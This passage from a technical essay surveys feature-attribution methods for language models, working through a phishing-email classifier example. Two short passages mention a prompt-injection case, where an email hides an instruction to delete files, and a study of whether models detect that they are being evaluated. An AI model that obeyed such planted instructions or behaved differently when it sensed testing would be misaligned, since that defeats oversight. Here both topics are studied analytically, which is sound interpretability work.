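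Some methods use only the size of the gradient. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) chooses a direction v in the model's final state and measures a token's influence as the length of vᵀJ, where J is the matrix of derivatives of that state with respect to the token's embedding. Depending on v, this length measures the token's influence on one logit, on the whole distribution of next tokens or on the model's confidence. The last two measures did better than established gradient methods in 10 of 12 tests. But a length is never negative, so none of these scores could show that the greeting by full name pushes the classification toward "No".

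More generally, the gradient describes the model's behaviour only near the input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate this with the function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat afterwards. If the reference is 0 and the input is 2, the input accounts for the whole rise, but the gradient at 2 is zero, so the first-order attribution is also zero. Explaining a margin avoids one common case of this problem. Oh and Schuler note that the gradient of a log-probability shrinks toward zero as the model becomes certain, whereas a difference between logits has no such upper limit. Even then, neurons inside the network can still be in a flat region.

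Sundararajan and colleagues' solution, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from the reference to the input:

integrated gradient of input i = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂m/∂xᵢ at x′ + α(x − x′) dα

In the example, the gradient is 1 for half of the line and 0 for the other half, so the attribution is 2 × ½ = 1, the full change. The attributions always add up to m(x) − m(x′), a property called completeness. Many other paths between the same two points also have this property. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that the straight line is the only path that always gives equal credit to inputs with interchangeable roles. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. It also gives several sets of conditions that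 do single the method out, so calling it the right method depends on accepting one of those sets.

On text, the integrated-gradients line often starts from an all-zero embedding and runs through points that lie between real words and correspond to no possible email. Completeness, the property that attributions sum to the change in score, can also fail. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) tested a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks. The choice of subnetworks switches abruptly along the line, and these jumps have no gradient. With 200 steps along the line, the median gap between the sum of attributions and the true change in score was 47% of that change. Using the subnetworks chosen for the real text along the whole line reduced the median gap to 17%.

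### Passing a score backward through the layers

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the score at the output and hands it back one layer at a time. A unit j with relevance Rⱼ divides it among the units that fed it, and each of those units adds up what it receives:

Rⱼ = sum over i of Rᵢ←ⱼ, and Rᵢ = sum over j of Rᵢ←ⱼ

In a linear layer, the usual rule divides a unit's relevance among its inputs in proportion to what each supplied. If a unit has relevance 2.0 and its two inputs supplied 3 and 1, they receive 1.5 and 0.5. Attention and normalisation need their own rules, and different rules produce different versions of LRP. Sundararajan and colleagues object that two networks that give the same output for every input can receive different attributions because they are built differently. This is a serious flaw if the goal is to explain input–output behaviour, but perhaps a smaller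 one for researchers who want to understand a particular network.

In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied LRP to ordinary benchmark failures instead of specially built sentences. They collected 926 failures by small Qwen3 models on instruction following, agent tasks, mathematics and coding. For each failure, they looked for the earliest wrong token and an alternative token that would have led the model to a correct answer. They then used a version of LRP called AttnLRP to divide the difference between the two tokens' logits among the input tokens. Only 17% to 41% of failures, depending on the benchmark, yielded a usable pair with a difference above 1 logit. The most common obstacle was that no alternative token led to a correct answer. A yes/no classifier avoids this problem because the other label is always available as the alternative.

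The two annotators judged that a heatmap over the input was enough to explain most of the usable failures in instruction following, agent tasks and coding. Many failures in mathematics remained unexplained even after Tan and colleagues traced relevance through the intermediate layers. The most common diagnosis was that the model gave too little weight to a relevant token. For example, a 0.6-billion-parameter model used a comma despite an instruction not to use commas. The word "commas" in the instruction did not count against the comma in that model, although it clearly did in a 4-billion-parameter one.

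The design partly guarantees this diagnosis, because the wrong token won in every case. The evidence against that token was therefore too weak by definition, and the heatmap adds only the location of the weakness. Locating it also took some judgement. Before discussing their definitions, the two annotators agreed in 47% to 71% of cases on whether the attributions explained the failure. Afterwards, they agreed in 88% of 34 coding cases.

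A masking test on 60 failures gives firmer support. Tan and colleagues masked the highest-ranked tokens one at a time until the model no longer preferred the wrong token. This took an average of 1.7 tokens with AttnLRP, 2.0 with another version of LRP and 3.7 with plain gradients. The test didn't include a random ranking for comparison, and it is easier to stop a model preferring the wrong token than to make it prefer the right one. Still, LRP seems to rank influential tokens higher than gradients do.

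Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaTrace*, also work backward, but from a measured change. They run the model on the original text and on a copy in which a neutral end-of-text token replaces the words under study. A gradient is the slope of a tangent at one point. DeltaTrace uses the slope of the secant, the line through the two values that an activation actually took:

slope = (output in original − output in copy) / (input in original − input in copy)

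For the flat function above, the secant from 0 to 2 has a slope of ½, which gives the correct total of 1 without intermediate steps. Where an attention weight and the content it multiplies both change, DeltaTrace splits their joint effect equally. The tokens' scores are signed and add up to the measured change. Liang and colleagues compared seven methods on 13 retrieval and reasoning tasks, using Qwen3-8B. They deleted the highest-ranked tokens first and measured how quickly the response became improbable. DeltaTrace did best on 10 of the tasks. The other three all required looking up several keys at once. Since DeltaTrace chains slopes from separate operations, Sundararajan and colleagues' objection to LRP probably applies to it too.

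### Removing passages, and Shapley values

The most direct approach needs no access to the inside of the model. The analyst deletes a passage and runs the model again:

removal effect of passage s = m(email) − m(email without s)

In *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (2025), Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues discuss how to trace contributions by removing parts of a long text. Single tokens are usually too small to remove, since deleting one can leave half a word. They first remove whole sentences or paragraphs, then divide only the most important ones into phrases and words. An email of 20 sentences needs 21 runs in the first round, and splitting two of those sentences into ten words each needs another 20. They also use a variant that removes a few passages at a time and fits a linear model to the results, with perhaps five or ten runs per passage.

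Deleting text can make what remains incoherent as well as remove evidence. If the threat to close the account is deleted, "this" in the next sentence, "Click below to prevent this", no longer refers to anything. That might make the model more or less likely to flag the email, and either effect would be included in the threat's score.

Removing one passage also tests it only in the company of all the others. Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, average over every possible company:

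φᵢ = sum over sets S without i of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of passages and v(S) is the margin when only the passages in S are present. The formula gives the average change in the margin when passage i is added, taken over every possible order of adding the passages. The values always sum to the difference in margin between the full email and the empty one. Ten passages have 1,024 subsets and twenty have over a million, so in practice researchers sample the subsets or restrict them.

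The formula doesn't specify what an absent passage is. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, describes the definition of absence as often the most consequential choice for Shapley values. An analyst could replace the email's link with links drawn from all other emails, or only with links from emails that resemble the rest of this one. Emails that name this bank mostly contain its real address, so the second definition compares the fraudulent link mostly with genuine ones, which will make it look more important. The two definitions agree only if the passages are statistically independent, and the parts of an email are not.

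Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method depends on assumptions. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

### Two toy functions

Two small functions show why the methods disagree. Let a = 1 if the email threatens to close the account and b = 1 if it sets a deadline, with 0 for absence and as the reference value. Both are present in the phishing email, so a = b = 1. Suppose the model's response to them is one of the following:

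- "Either is enough": 4·min(1, a + b)
- "Both are needed": 4·max(0, a + b − 1)

Both functions give 4 logits for the email, which contains both passages, and 0 for an email with neither. If only one passage is present, the "either is enough" function gives 4 and the "both are needed" function gives 0.

| Method | "Either is enough": a, b | "Both are needed": a, b |
|---|---|---|
| First-order attribution (gradient × activation) | 0, 0 | 4, 4 |
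| Removing one passage | 0, 0 | 4, 4 |
| Shapley values | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

When either passage alone is enough, removing one changes nothing because the other still produces the full 4 logits. The gradient is also zero, since a + b = 2 is well into the flat part. When both are needed, removing either one loses all 4 logits, and the gradient for each is 4. The attributions then sum to 8, although the output is 4.

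A passage's Shapley value is its average contribution over the two orders in which the passages can be added. When either passage is enough, the first one added contributes 4 and the second contributes 0, so each averages 2. When both are needed, the first contributes 0 and the second contributes 4, so each again averages 2. Integrated gradients increases a and b together from 0 to 1. The slope with respect to each is 4 during the first half of the path when either passage is enough, and during the second half when both are needed, so each passage gets 2 in both cases.

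All of these numbers are correct, but they don't all measure the same thing. The removal effect is how much the margin would change if this passage were missing and the rest stayed. First-order attribution estimates that change by extrapolating from a tiny one, and it is right here only because both functions are linear between the input and the point where one passage is gone. A Shapley value is the average amount this passage adds to the margin when passages are included in random order. An integrated gradient measures how much of the change in the margin comes from this passage as all of them increase together from the reference.

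Integrated gradients and Shapley values can also differ. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂) with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3 and a reference of zero for both. Along the straight line from the reference to the inputs, x₁ is always the smaller, so integrated gradients assign it the whole output of 1. Shapley values assign ½ to each input, because the output stays at zero until both inputs are set to their actual values. The researchers call the choice between these results somewhat subjective.

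To find out whether a fraudster could evade the filter by leaving out the deadline, the mail administrator needs the 0 or the 4 from removing the deadline alone, because the pair of 2s is the same for both functions. The 2s are useful for dividing the 4 logits fairly between the two passages. Removing both passages together also helps. It takes one extra run and lowers the output by 4 for either function. If the drops from the single removals add up to much less than the drop from the joint removal, this suggests that the passages can replace each other. If they add up to more, it suggests that the passages depend on each other.

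The toy functions also make the exactness of token-wise decomposition less impressive, because it depends on the bias term. For "either is enough", the method assigns 0 to each passage and 4 to the bias term. For "both are needed", it assigns 4 to each passage and −4 to the bias term. Both sums equal 4, but a chart without the bias term would show no evidence in the first case and twice the correct total in the second.

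### The Attribution Contract

Nguyen proposes that anyone who publishes attributions for a generative model should state five things, which together make up an "Attribution Contract". For the phishing email they might be:

| Element | For the phishing email |
|---|---|
| Score | The margin between "Yes" and "No" |
| What the analyst holds fixed | The instruction around the email |
| Output explained | The first token of the answer |
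| Generation process | One pass from the prompt to the answer |
| Eligible inputs | The words of the email |

Nguyen found that the choice of score changes how the input tokens rank. For 120 factual questions, Nguyen applied integrated gradients to the same output token three times, to explain its logit, its log-probability and its probability. The three rankings of the prompt's tokens had correlations of only 0.47 to 0.62 with each other. A heatmap that explains the probability of "Yes" is therefore not a substitute for one that explains the margin.

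The choice of which tokens can receive credit matters at least as much. When every token could receive credit, 36% of it went to formatting tokens, such as the markers at the start of the text and between turns of the conversation. Much of this went to the first token, which absorbs attention in many models without carrying any content. If an analyst lets these tokens receive credit alongside the email, the email's share will look small for reasons unrelated to phishing.

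The contract doesn't specify the reference value or what absence means, so an analyst should add both from Sarpong and Commey's list. It does imply that a deletion test should remove only eligible inputs and measure the same score. By that standard, the rankings for the mixture-of-experts model were better than random ones for 91% of output tokens, even though the attributions often failed to add up. The size of the discrepancy was barely related to how well the attributions ranked the tokens. Analysts therefore shouldn't discard a ranking just because the sum is incomplete, but they should avoid reporting the individual figures in logits.

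### Models that reason before they answer

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Suppose the model first writes "The link does not belong to the bank, so this is probably fraud" and then "Yes". The reasoning is part of the model's input when it produces "Yes", so the word "fraud" may well receive most of the credit. It would be wrong to conclude that the email hardly mattered. Nguyen calls this mistake the self-attribution fallacy, because it treats attribution to the model's own earlier words as attribution to the prompt.

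Even with answers of at most 16 tokens, the model's own words received 29% of the credit in Nguyen's experiment, more than the 25% that went to the question. Holding those words fixed and making them ineligible for credit also changed the ranking of the prompt's tokens, with a rank correlation of 0.63 between the old and new rankings.

Holding the reasoning fixed measures only what the email adds once the reasoning is written, and omits the email's effect on the reasoning itself. The email may add very little if the reasoning already contains the verdict. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), which studies models that take images as well as text, makes the same distinction between evidence that affects the answer directly and evidence that affects it through intermediate reasoning.

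Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, add the indirect routes. For each token or sentence that the model wrote, they use an existing attribution method to score everything before it, set negative scores to zero and scale the rest to sum to 1. These shares form a matrix A, and the total influence along routes of every length is

A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹

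where I is the identity matrix. Suppose "Yes" draws 20% of its credit directly from the link, 10% from the urgent wording and 70% from the reasoning, which itself draws 80% from the link and 20% from the urgent wording. The link's total is 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.76, and the total for urgent wording is 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.24. Counting only direct influence would have given 0.2 and 0.1. In Walker and Ewetz's tests, adding the indirect routes improved the underlying attribution methods, with average gains of up to 40%.

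The drawback is that the result is no longer in logits and has no signs. The greeting by full name, which counts against phishing, would receive zero or be lost in the scaling. Walker and Ewetz drop negative scores because multiplying them along a chain makes the totals unstable. Liang and colleagues keep the signs by explaining the log-probability of the entire response, including the reasoning. This score differs from the margin, and a word in the email can receive a high score merely because the model quotes it in its reasoning.

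Other researchers study the reasoning itself. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, fit a causal model to the parts of one piece of reasoning to estimate how much each part affects the probability of later output. *Thought Anchors* (2025) replaces a sentence of the reasoning with one with a different meaning, lets the model continue, and compares the final answers over 100 continuations. The most influential sentences tend to be those where the model plans or backtracks. For the phishing email, one such sentence might be "First I should check where the link goes", which contains no evidence.

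An analyst can also resample after changing the prompt, by deleting the link from the email and having the model reason from the beginning many times. Suppose the share of "Yes" answers falls from 90% to 40%, but deleting the link while keeping the original reasoning lowers the margin by only 0.1. The link then had a large effect, nearly all of it through the reasoning the model wrote. The resampled figure is usually the relevant one for someone who runs a mail filter, because the model would not have reasoned about the link if the email had arrived without it.

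## Grouping contributions into categories of evidence

The 1.6 in "urgent wording counted for 1.6" is the sum of two contributions, +1.2 from a feature for threats of account closure and +0.4 from a feature for short deadlines. Deciding that these two features, and no others, stand for urgent wording is harder than adding their contributions. A real chart requires many such decisions. In the six models without a softcap in *Sparse Readout Prism*, between 65 and 107 features typically accounted for 80% of the sum of the contributions' absolute values.

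### Labelling the features

A feature's label depends on which passages the labeller sees. Suppose the account-closure feature responds most strongly to threats from banks and more weakly to ordinary subscription reminders. A labeller who saw only the strongest examples would write "threats of account closure", which would be misleading for an email that activates the feature weakly. For this reason, *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used 20 examples per feature, five from each of four levels of activation strength.

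Kim and colleagues' system helps researchers check the labels of 16,384 SAE features from Gemma-2-9b. Three language models each describe every feature. Automatic tests then measure how well each description picks out the passages, or the exact tokens, that activate the feature. Researchers inspect a sample, and a classifier extends their judgements to the rest. Some descriptions miss a surface pattern, such as a shared word fragment, and others miss a topic or tone. For example, a feature for words in capitals could be labelled "urgent warnings" because many warnings are in capitals. A better description would fix that label, but it would not help with a feature whose examples have nothing in common. Kim and colleagues treat agreement between the three models as a sign of reliability, but note that it may reflect shared biases.

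Even an accurate description of what activates a feature may not describe its effect on the output. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) compares the tokens that most strongly activate a feature with the 20 tokens whose logits the feature's direction raises most. In two Gemma-2 models, the lists often overlapped in early layers but hardly at all in the last third of the network. One late feature promoted forms of the word "hair", but its top activating tokens included none of the words it promoted.

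This matters for the phishing chart because its features come from the final state. A feature there might carry information about urgent wording, or it might mostly help to produce the word "Yes". The passages that activate it may not be enough to tell which. The analyst can also replace the urgent sentences with neutral ones and check whether the feature's activation at the last position falls.

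### Assigning features to categories

*Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a fairly typical procedure. GPT-4o suggested categories from each feature's top tokens and example contexts. Two experts then assigned categories independently, and a third settled disagreements. Their rules were to choose the dominant category when several applied, and "Uncategorized" when the evidence supported no single interpretation. The first two experts agreed on 84.2% of features, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.79 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). This is high, but both had seen GPT-4o's suggestions, which probably made their answers more similar.

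The rules matter because features often fit more than one category. Suppose the links group's +1.1 consists of +0.7 from a feature for mismatched addresses and +0.4 from a feature for instructions like "Click below to prevent this". The second feature concerns both links and urgency.

| Treatment of the +0.4 feature | Urgent wording | Links | Sum of the whole chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links only | +1.6 | +1.1 | +2.0 |
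| Urgent wording only | +2.0 | +0.7 | +2.0 |
| Half to each | +1.8 | +0.9 | +2.0 |
| Full amount to both | +2.0 | +1.1 | +2.4 |

The first three treatments are defensible, but urgent wording contributes 0.5 logits more than links under one and 1.3 more under another. An analyst who has already seen the results could choose the treatment that gives the more appealing explanation, so it is much safer to fix the categories and the rule for overlaps before looking at the contributions.

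The last treatment counts 0.4 logits twice. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) points out that group totals add up to the whole only if each feature belongs to exactly one group. For other groupings, it adds a residual group and rescales the totals. In the phishing chart, rescaling the last row to sum to 2.0 would give urgent wording +1.67, which is not the sum of any set of its features. The totals are easier to interpret when the shared feature is assigned to one group or its contribution is split between groups.

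### Signed sums, absolute sums and means

Suppose another email has two features in the known-sender category. The bank's name contributes −5 and an unfamiliar reply address contributes +5. Their signed sum is 0, and the sum of their absolute values is 10. The 0 is the category's correct net contribution to the margin, but a reader who saw only that number might conclude that the model ignored the sender. Comparing it with the 10 reveals the conflict, but not the sign of either contribution.

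The number of features in a category also affects the comparison. A possible breakdown of the original phishing email is:

| Category | Features | Signed sum | Absolute sum | Mean per feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent wording | +1.2, +0.4 | +1.6 | 1.6 | +0.80 |
| Links | +0.7, +0.4 | +1.1 | 1.1 | +0.55 |
| Known sender | −1.5, −0.2, +0.8 | −0.9 | 2.5 | −0.30 |
| Formatting | 25 at +0.1, 20 at −0.1 | +0.5 | 4.5 | +0.01 |

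Formatting has by far the largest absolute sum, although none of its features contributes more than 0.1. A category with 45 features accumulates a large absolute sum even if most of them are close to noise. Its signed sum can also grow if the small contributions happen to mostly have the same sign.

Dividing by the number of features removes this advantage, but the result then depends on how finely the dictionary divides a concept. If the dictionary split the account-closure feature into two features at +0.6 each, the mean for urgent wording would fall from 0.80 to 0.53 even though the model had not changed.

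The signed sum is usually the best main figure because it is the only one of the three that adds up to the margin. Reporting the positive and negative parts next to it, such as +2.5 and −2.0 for formatting, shows when features in a category conflict. These figures describe a single email, and averaging them over many emails raises separate problems.

### Feature splitting and absorption

Training a larger dictionary often replaces one feature with two, which is called feature splitting. *A is for Absorption* (2024) measured this using probes that predict a word's first letter from a limited number of SAE features. For the letter L, allowing two features instead of one made the probe much more accurate, so the dictionary had apparently split "starts with L" in two. For N, a second feature made little difference. Splitting was more common in SAEs with fewer active features.

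Splitting does little harm if all the pieces go into the same category, since their signed sum still includes every contribution. It matters more when the boundary between the pieces is arbitrary. Kim and colleagues show two features that both activate on tokens beginning with "sta". Each looks reasonable alone, so checking labels one at a time won't reveal the problem. Their system compares pairs of features with similar directions.

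Absorption is harder to notice. An absorbed feature seems to track a concept but stays inactive on some examples, where a more specific feature activates instead. Suppose the phishing email said "suspended" instead of "closed", and the dictionary had a feature for the word "suspended" that activated in place of the account-closure feature. The "suspended" feature might then contribute the +1.2 instead. If a labeller had put that feature under "account vocabulary", the total for urgent wording would fall from +1.6 to +0.4, although the model might have treated the two threats identically.

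SAE training encourages this because it rewards using few features, and one specific feature can represent what would otherwise take two. *A is for Absorption* found higher absorption rates in wider and sparser SAEs. A larger dictionary may therefore give more specific labels but less complete categories.

### Removing a whole category

Contributions to the final readout add up, but the effects of removing features earlier in the network may not, because later layers respond to the features that remain. Two features can substitute for each other, as the threat and the deadline did in the "either is enough" function.

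*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) found this pattern in eleven attention heads involved in GPT-2 small's name-completion task, some of which act as backups when the main ones are missing. Removing the heads one at a time lowered the margin by amounts that summed to 0.67. Removing all eleven together lowered it by 1.30, about half of the original 2.57. For a random set of eleven heads, the joint effect was close to the sum of the individual effects.

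Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, measured how often SAE features behave this way. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active features, removed random subsets and recorded the model's response. They then fitted a model that gives each feature one fixed effect and adds the effects up. The share of variation that this misses is

additivity residual = (variance the best additive model misses) / (total variance of the response)

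For the "either is enough" function, the output is 0 with neither passage and 4 with one or both. The best additive model starts at 1 and adds 2 for each passage, so it predicts 1 with neither passage, 3 with one and 5 with both. Its mean squared error is 1 and the total variance is 3, so the residual is one third of the variance.

The residuals in real models were often much smaller. For subject–verb agreement in Mistral-7B, the median was about 2%, compared with 12% for arbitrary directions covering the same part of the activation. Across 18 model–task combinations, the additive predictions ranked unseen subsets almost perfectly, with an average rank correlation of 0.98. Adding a term for every pair of features raised the average correlation above 0.99.

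These results are fairly reassuring, but they don't guarantee that the effects of features within a category of evidence will add up. Ma and colleagues chose features by activation, and features that respond to similar material may be more likely to replace each other. The additive model also did much worse when they steered Llama-3.1 8B on a question-answering benchmark by adding 16 feature directions. It left 64% of the variation unexplained, and including pairwise interactions only reduced that to 39%. The simplest safeguard is to remove the whole category at once and report that effect separately from the sum of the individual effects.

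Shapley values can also change when an analyst groups inputs before computing them. *groupShapley* (2021) treats each group as a single player and gives conditions under which the group's value equals the sum of its members' values. *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot* (2021) traces the difference to interactions between groups. Suppose an account threat, a deadline and a suspicious link add 3 logits, but only when all three are present. If each input is its own player, each gets a Shapley value of 1, so urgent wording (the threat and the deadline) totals 2 and links total 1. If the threat and deadline are grouped as one player, urgent wording and links each get 1.5. A category can therefore receive more credit just because the analyst divided it into more parts.

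Grouping the input also avoids the need to label internal features. In *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks*, Vitale, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) divided programming prompts into units, such as the task description and individual constraints, and calculated a Shapley value for each. As a check, they inserted irrelevant units that left the output unchanged, and these units received negligible scores. A mail administrator could run the same check by inserting a footer that doesn't affect the margin. However, the scores run from 0 to 1, so they have no sign.

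### Sparse Readout Prism

*Sparse Readout Prism*, from the University of Cambridge, offers an unusually complete example of moving from individual contributions to groups. Its dictionary reconstructs the rows of the unembedding matrix instead of activations, writing the row for token v as

row of v = μ + zᵥ₁d₁ + zᵥ₂d₂ + … + rᵥ

where μ is the average row, dᵢ is a feature direction, zᵥᵢ is the amount of that feature in the row, and rᵥ is the error. In the main experiments, each row uses at most 256 features. For a final state h, a feature's contribution to the margin between tokens A and B is

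contribution of feature i = (z_Aᵢ − z_Bᵢ) × (h·dᵢ)

The average row cancels out in a margin. In each feature's contribution, the first factor is the feature's activation in the two tokens' rows, so it depends only on those tokens, while the second factor depends on the text. In an ordinary SAE, the activation comes from the text instead. For "Yes" and "No", the features might concern agreement, refusal or capitalisation, and none of them has to correspond to urgent wording.

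In the main example, "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a", Qwen3.5-2B gives "bug" a logit 20.37 higher than "insect". Features contribute +20.43 to this margin, and the remainder is −0.06. Features for defects, crashes and debugging support "bug". In a prompt about a child watching something crawl, insect features instead support "bug" over "error". The margin there is 7.7 logits, with +6.2 from features and a remainder of about +1.4, so the reconstruction is noticeably worse.

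Another example is a prompt injection, an instruction hidden in material that a model processes. The task is to summarise an email, but the email contains an instruction to delete files. Qwen3.5-2B's logit for "delete" is 4.0 higher than its logit for "summarize". Three deletion features contribute −2.94, −1.70 and −1.61. The paper's chart merges them into a single bar of −6.24 because their top tokens overlap, which is clearer than showing three bars with almost identical labels.

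To test whether such groups carry useful information, *Sparse Readout Prism* used a benchmark of 20 ambiguous words in labelled contexts. For each sense of a word, it selected the eight features whose average contribution in the training examples differed most between that sense and the others. It then put the features on a common scale and assigned each new context to the sense whose eight features had the largest total contribution. Neither step used the features' descriptive labels. The table gives balanced accuracy, which weights every sense equally.

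| Method | Qwen3.5-2B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Eight features per sense | 89.9% | 92.3% |
| Eight features chosen with shuffled sense labels | 40.8% | 40.7% |
| All feature contributions | 94.7% | 97.0% |
| Full final state | 95.8% | 97.1% |

The groups preserve most of the information about word sense, and the shuffled control shows that not just any eight features would work. But the test does not show that the model uses these groups to choose its next word. It scored the ambiguous word even when the model was unlikely to produce it, and the word's median rank in the smaller model was 174th.

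Another test measured how much the margin dropped when individual feature directions were removed from the final state. It covered about 260 margins in each of six models and, for each margin, removed the ten features with the largest contributions. Among margins that the dictionary reconstructed well, contributions explained 83% to 93% of the variation in the drops. For randomly chosen features, they explained at most 6%, but this is a weak comparison because many of those features may have contributed nothing.

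On average, the drops were about equal to the contributions in Ministral-3-8B, but 1.3 to 1.7 times as large in the Qwen3.5 models. The main reason, at least in the two smaller Qwen models, was that feature directions overlap. Removing a "crash" direction also removes part of a nearby "bug" direction, so adding the separate drops would count the shared part more than once. The test changes only the final state, so it doesn't show how earlier layers use these directions.

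Groups also seem more stable than single features. Retraining the dictionary with different random seeds produced matched directions with cosine similarities of only 0.31 to 0.34 at the larger size. But a new dictionary recovered 72–75% of the tokens that two other runs had both associated with the same side of a contrast. This is a good reason to report groups of related features and not to rely heavily on a single bar.

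### When labels mislead

A group of features can separate two sets of texts very well and still be mislabelled. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied whether models recognise that they are being tested. In an exploratory analysis of the small model Gemma-3-1B-Instruct, most of the SAE features with the largest average difference between evaluation and deployment prompts turned out to represent formatting artifacts.

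Feature 547, for example, appears to respond to casual prompt style rather than to evaluation. Its mean activation was between 13.8 and 46.6 in the three sets of casual prompts, and between 1.0 and 2.7 in the three sets of benchmark-style prompts, whether they concerned evaluation or deployment. An analyst who didn't separate the prompts by style could easily have called it an evaluation feature, because its mean was 23.1 on evaluation prompts and 15.9 on deployment prompts. The tokens its direction promotes are unused vocabulary entries with no recognisable meaning.

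Feature 15800 was the only interpretable exception. It promoted words for "statement" in several languages and averaged 12.3 on benchmark-style evaluation prompts but only 0.04 on casual ones. It seems to track the way benchmarks phrase assertions, so there is little support for calling it "awareness of evaluation". The phishing chart could fail in the same way if most fraudulent emails in the comparison set contained HTML and most legitimate ones were plain text.

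People also tend to accept a label that fits what they already believe. In *Fixing confirmation bias in feature attribution methods via semantic match*, Cinà, Fernández-Llaneza and colleagues (2023) give the example of a clinician who sees an explanation highlighting fat in the liver. Because fatty liver is relevant to the diagnosis, the clinician may assume that the model has learned to recognise it. The paper cites two studies that found confirmation bias in people using explanations of this kind.

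Cinà and colleagues propose writing down a hypothesis of the form "if A, then B" before looking at the explanations. For the mail filter, an example is "if an email threatens to close an account, the urgent-wording features contribute at least +0.5". The hypothesis's validity is the share of A cases in which B holds. Cinà and colleagues also measure how closely the explanations resemble those that satisfy the hypothesis, because a simple threshold treats +0.5 and +3.0 alike. The analyst should also check emails without threats. If the urgent-wording features contribute at least +0.5 to those too, even a validity of 100% would be no evidence that the features respond to threats.

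### Blind labels and shuffled categories

Blind labelling prevents the desired result from influencing the labels. The labeller sees the passages that activate a feature but not its contribution, the model's answer or the category that the analyst expects. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two researchers rated interpretations of 40 features without seeing each other's labels or the automatic scores. Their plausibility ratings were within one point of each other on a five-point scale in 92.5% of cases, but their classifications of how a feature's input related to its output matched in only 70% (kappa = 0.58). Labellers can therefore agree that a description is plausible but disagree about which category the feature belongs in.

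*Sparse Readout Prism* includes a similar audit. One author judged 85 of 99 labels readable, but only 66 had both a relevant meaning and a contribution in the expected direction. A language model then classified the features three times from their top tokens alone. All three runs agreed on 93.4% of features, but the majority classification matched the author's rating for only 81.8%. Agreement between runs of one model mostly measures its consistency, so the comparison with the author is more informative.

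To check whether a category's total is large for its size, the analyst can keep each feature's contribution fixed and randomly reassign the features to categories of the same sizes, perhaps 1,000 times. For example, the urgent-wording total of +1.6 is unusual if two random features reach it in only 20 shuffles, while the formatting total of +0.5 is not unusual if 45 random features reach it in 600. Shuffling doesn't test the category names. That requires labelled examples that the analyst didn't use to construct the categories.

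The shuffle should also match features by how often they are active. In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, features selected by an error-predicting classifier changed the margin by about 1.5 logits more than random features. But the selected features had a median activation frequency of 58%, compared with 0.13% for the random ones, and 95.5% of the selected features exceeded the audit's threshold for artifact risk. A comparison that ignores frequency could make a category look important only because it contains features that are active on most texts.

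Finally, the remainder needs its own line in the chart, preferably with a breakdown. The phishing email's −0.3 might consist of:

| Part of the remainder | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Feature for the instruction in the prompt | +3.0 |
| Other uncategorised features | −1.9 |
| Biases | −1.0 |
| Reconstruction error | −0.4 |

The uncategorised features add up to +1.1, as much as the links category. Breakdowns for models with built-in concepts, such as Steerling-8B, include a similar total for unknown concepts. If the uncategorised total is large, the analyst should label more features before concluding that urgent wording was the main evidence.

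## Direct contribution and total effect

Even a complete and well-labelled chart doesn't tell the mail administrator how the answer would change without one of its bars. Each bar shows only a direct contribution through the final readout. The answer to the administrator's question is the total effect, which requires a second run:

total effect = margin − margin after removing the component and rerunning all later layers

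McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, took these terms from causal inference. If the normalisation scale stays fixed, the two quantities differ only because later components behave differently after the removal:

total effect = direct contribution − (later components' contributions after the removal − their contributions before it)

The term in brackets can't be computed from the original run alone. Later layers would produce some output even without the component, so the second run is needed to measure how much of their output depends on it.

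### Erasure, compensation and relays

Suppose the phishing email's margin of 2.0 arises in one of three ways:

| Case | Component's contribution | Later components, before → after removal | Everything else | Margin, before → after | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | +2.0 | −1.8 → 0 | +1.8 | 2.0 → 1.8 | 0.2 |
| Compensation | +2.0 | 0 → +1.5 | 0 | 2.0 → 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Relay | 0 | +1.5 → 0 | +0.5 | 2.0 → 0.5 | 1.5 |

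In erasure, an early component adds 2.0 to the margin for "Yes", and a later component that takes this output as input subtracts 1.8. Removing the early component also removes the subtraction, so the margin falls by only 0.2. In compensation, nothing cancels the component's 2.0, but other components add 1.5 once it is removed, so the margin falls by only 0.5.

Ablation alone is not enough to distinguish erasure from compensation, because later contributions rise after the removal in both cases. In the original run, however, the eraser already contributes −1.8, while the backup contributes nothing. A bar of +2.0 is therefore misleading under erasure unless the chart also shows the −1.8, since most of the +2.0 never reaches the answer. If the later rise is compensation, the bar correctly describes how the model reached this answer, but not what it would do without the component.

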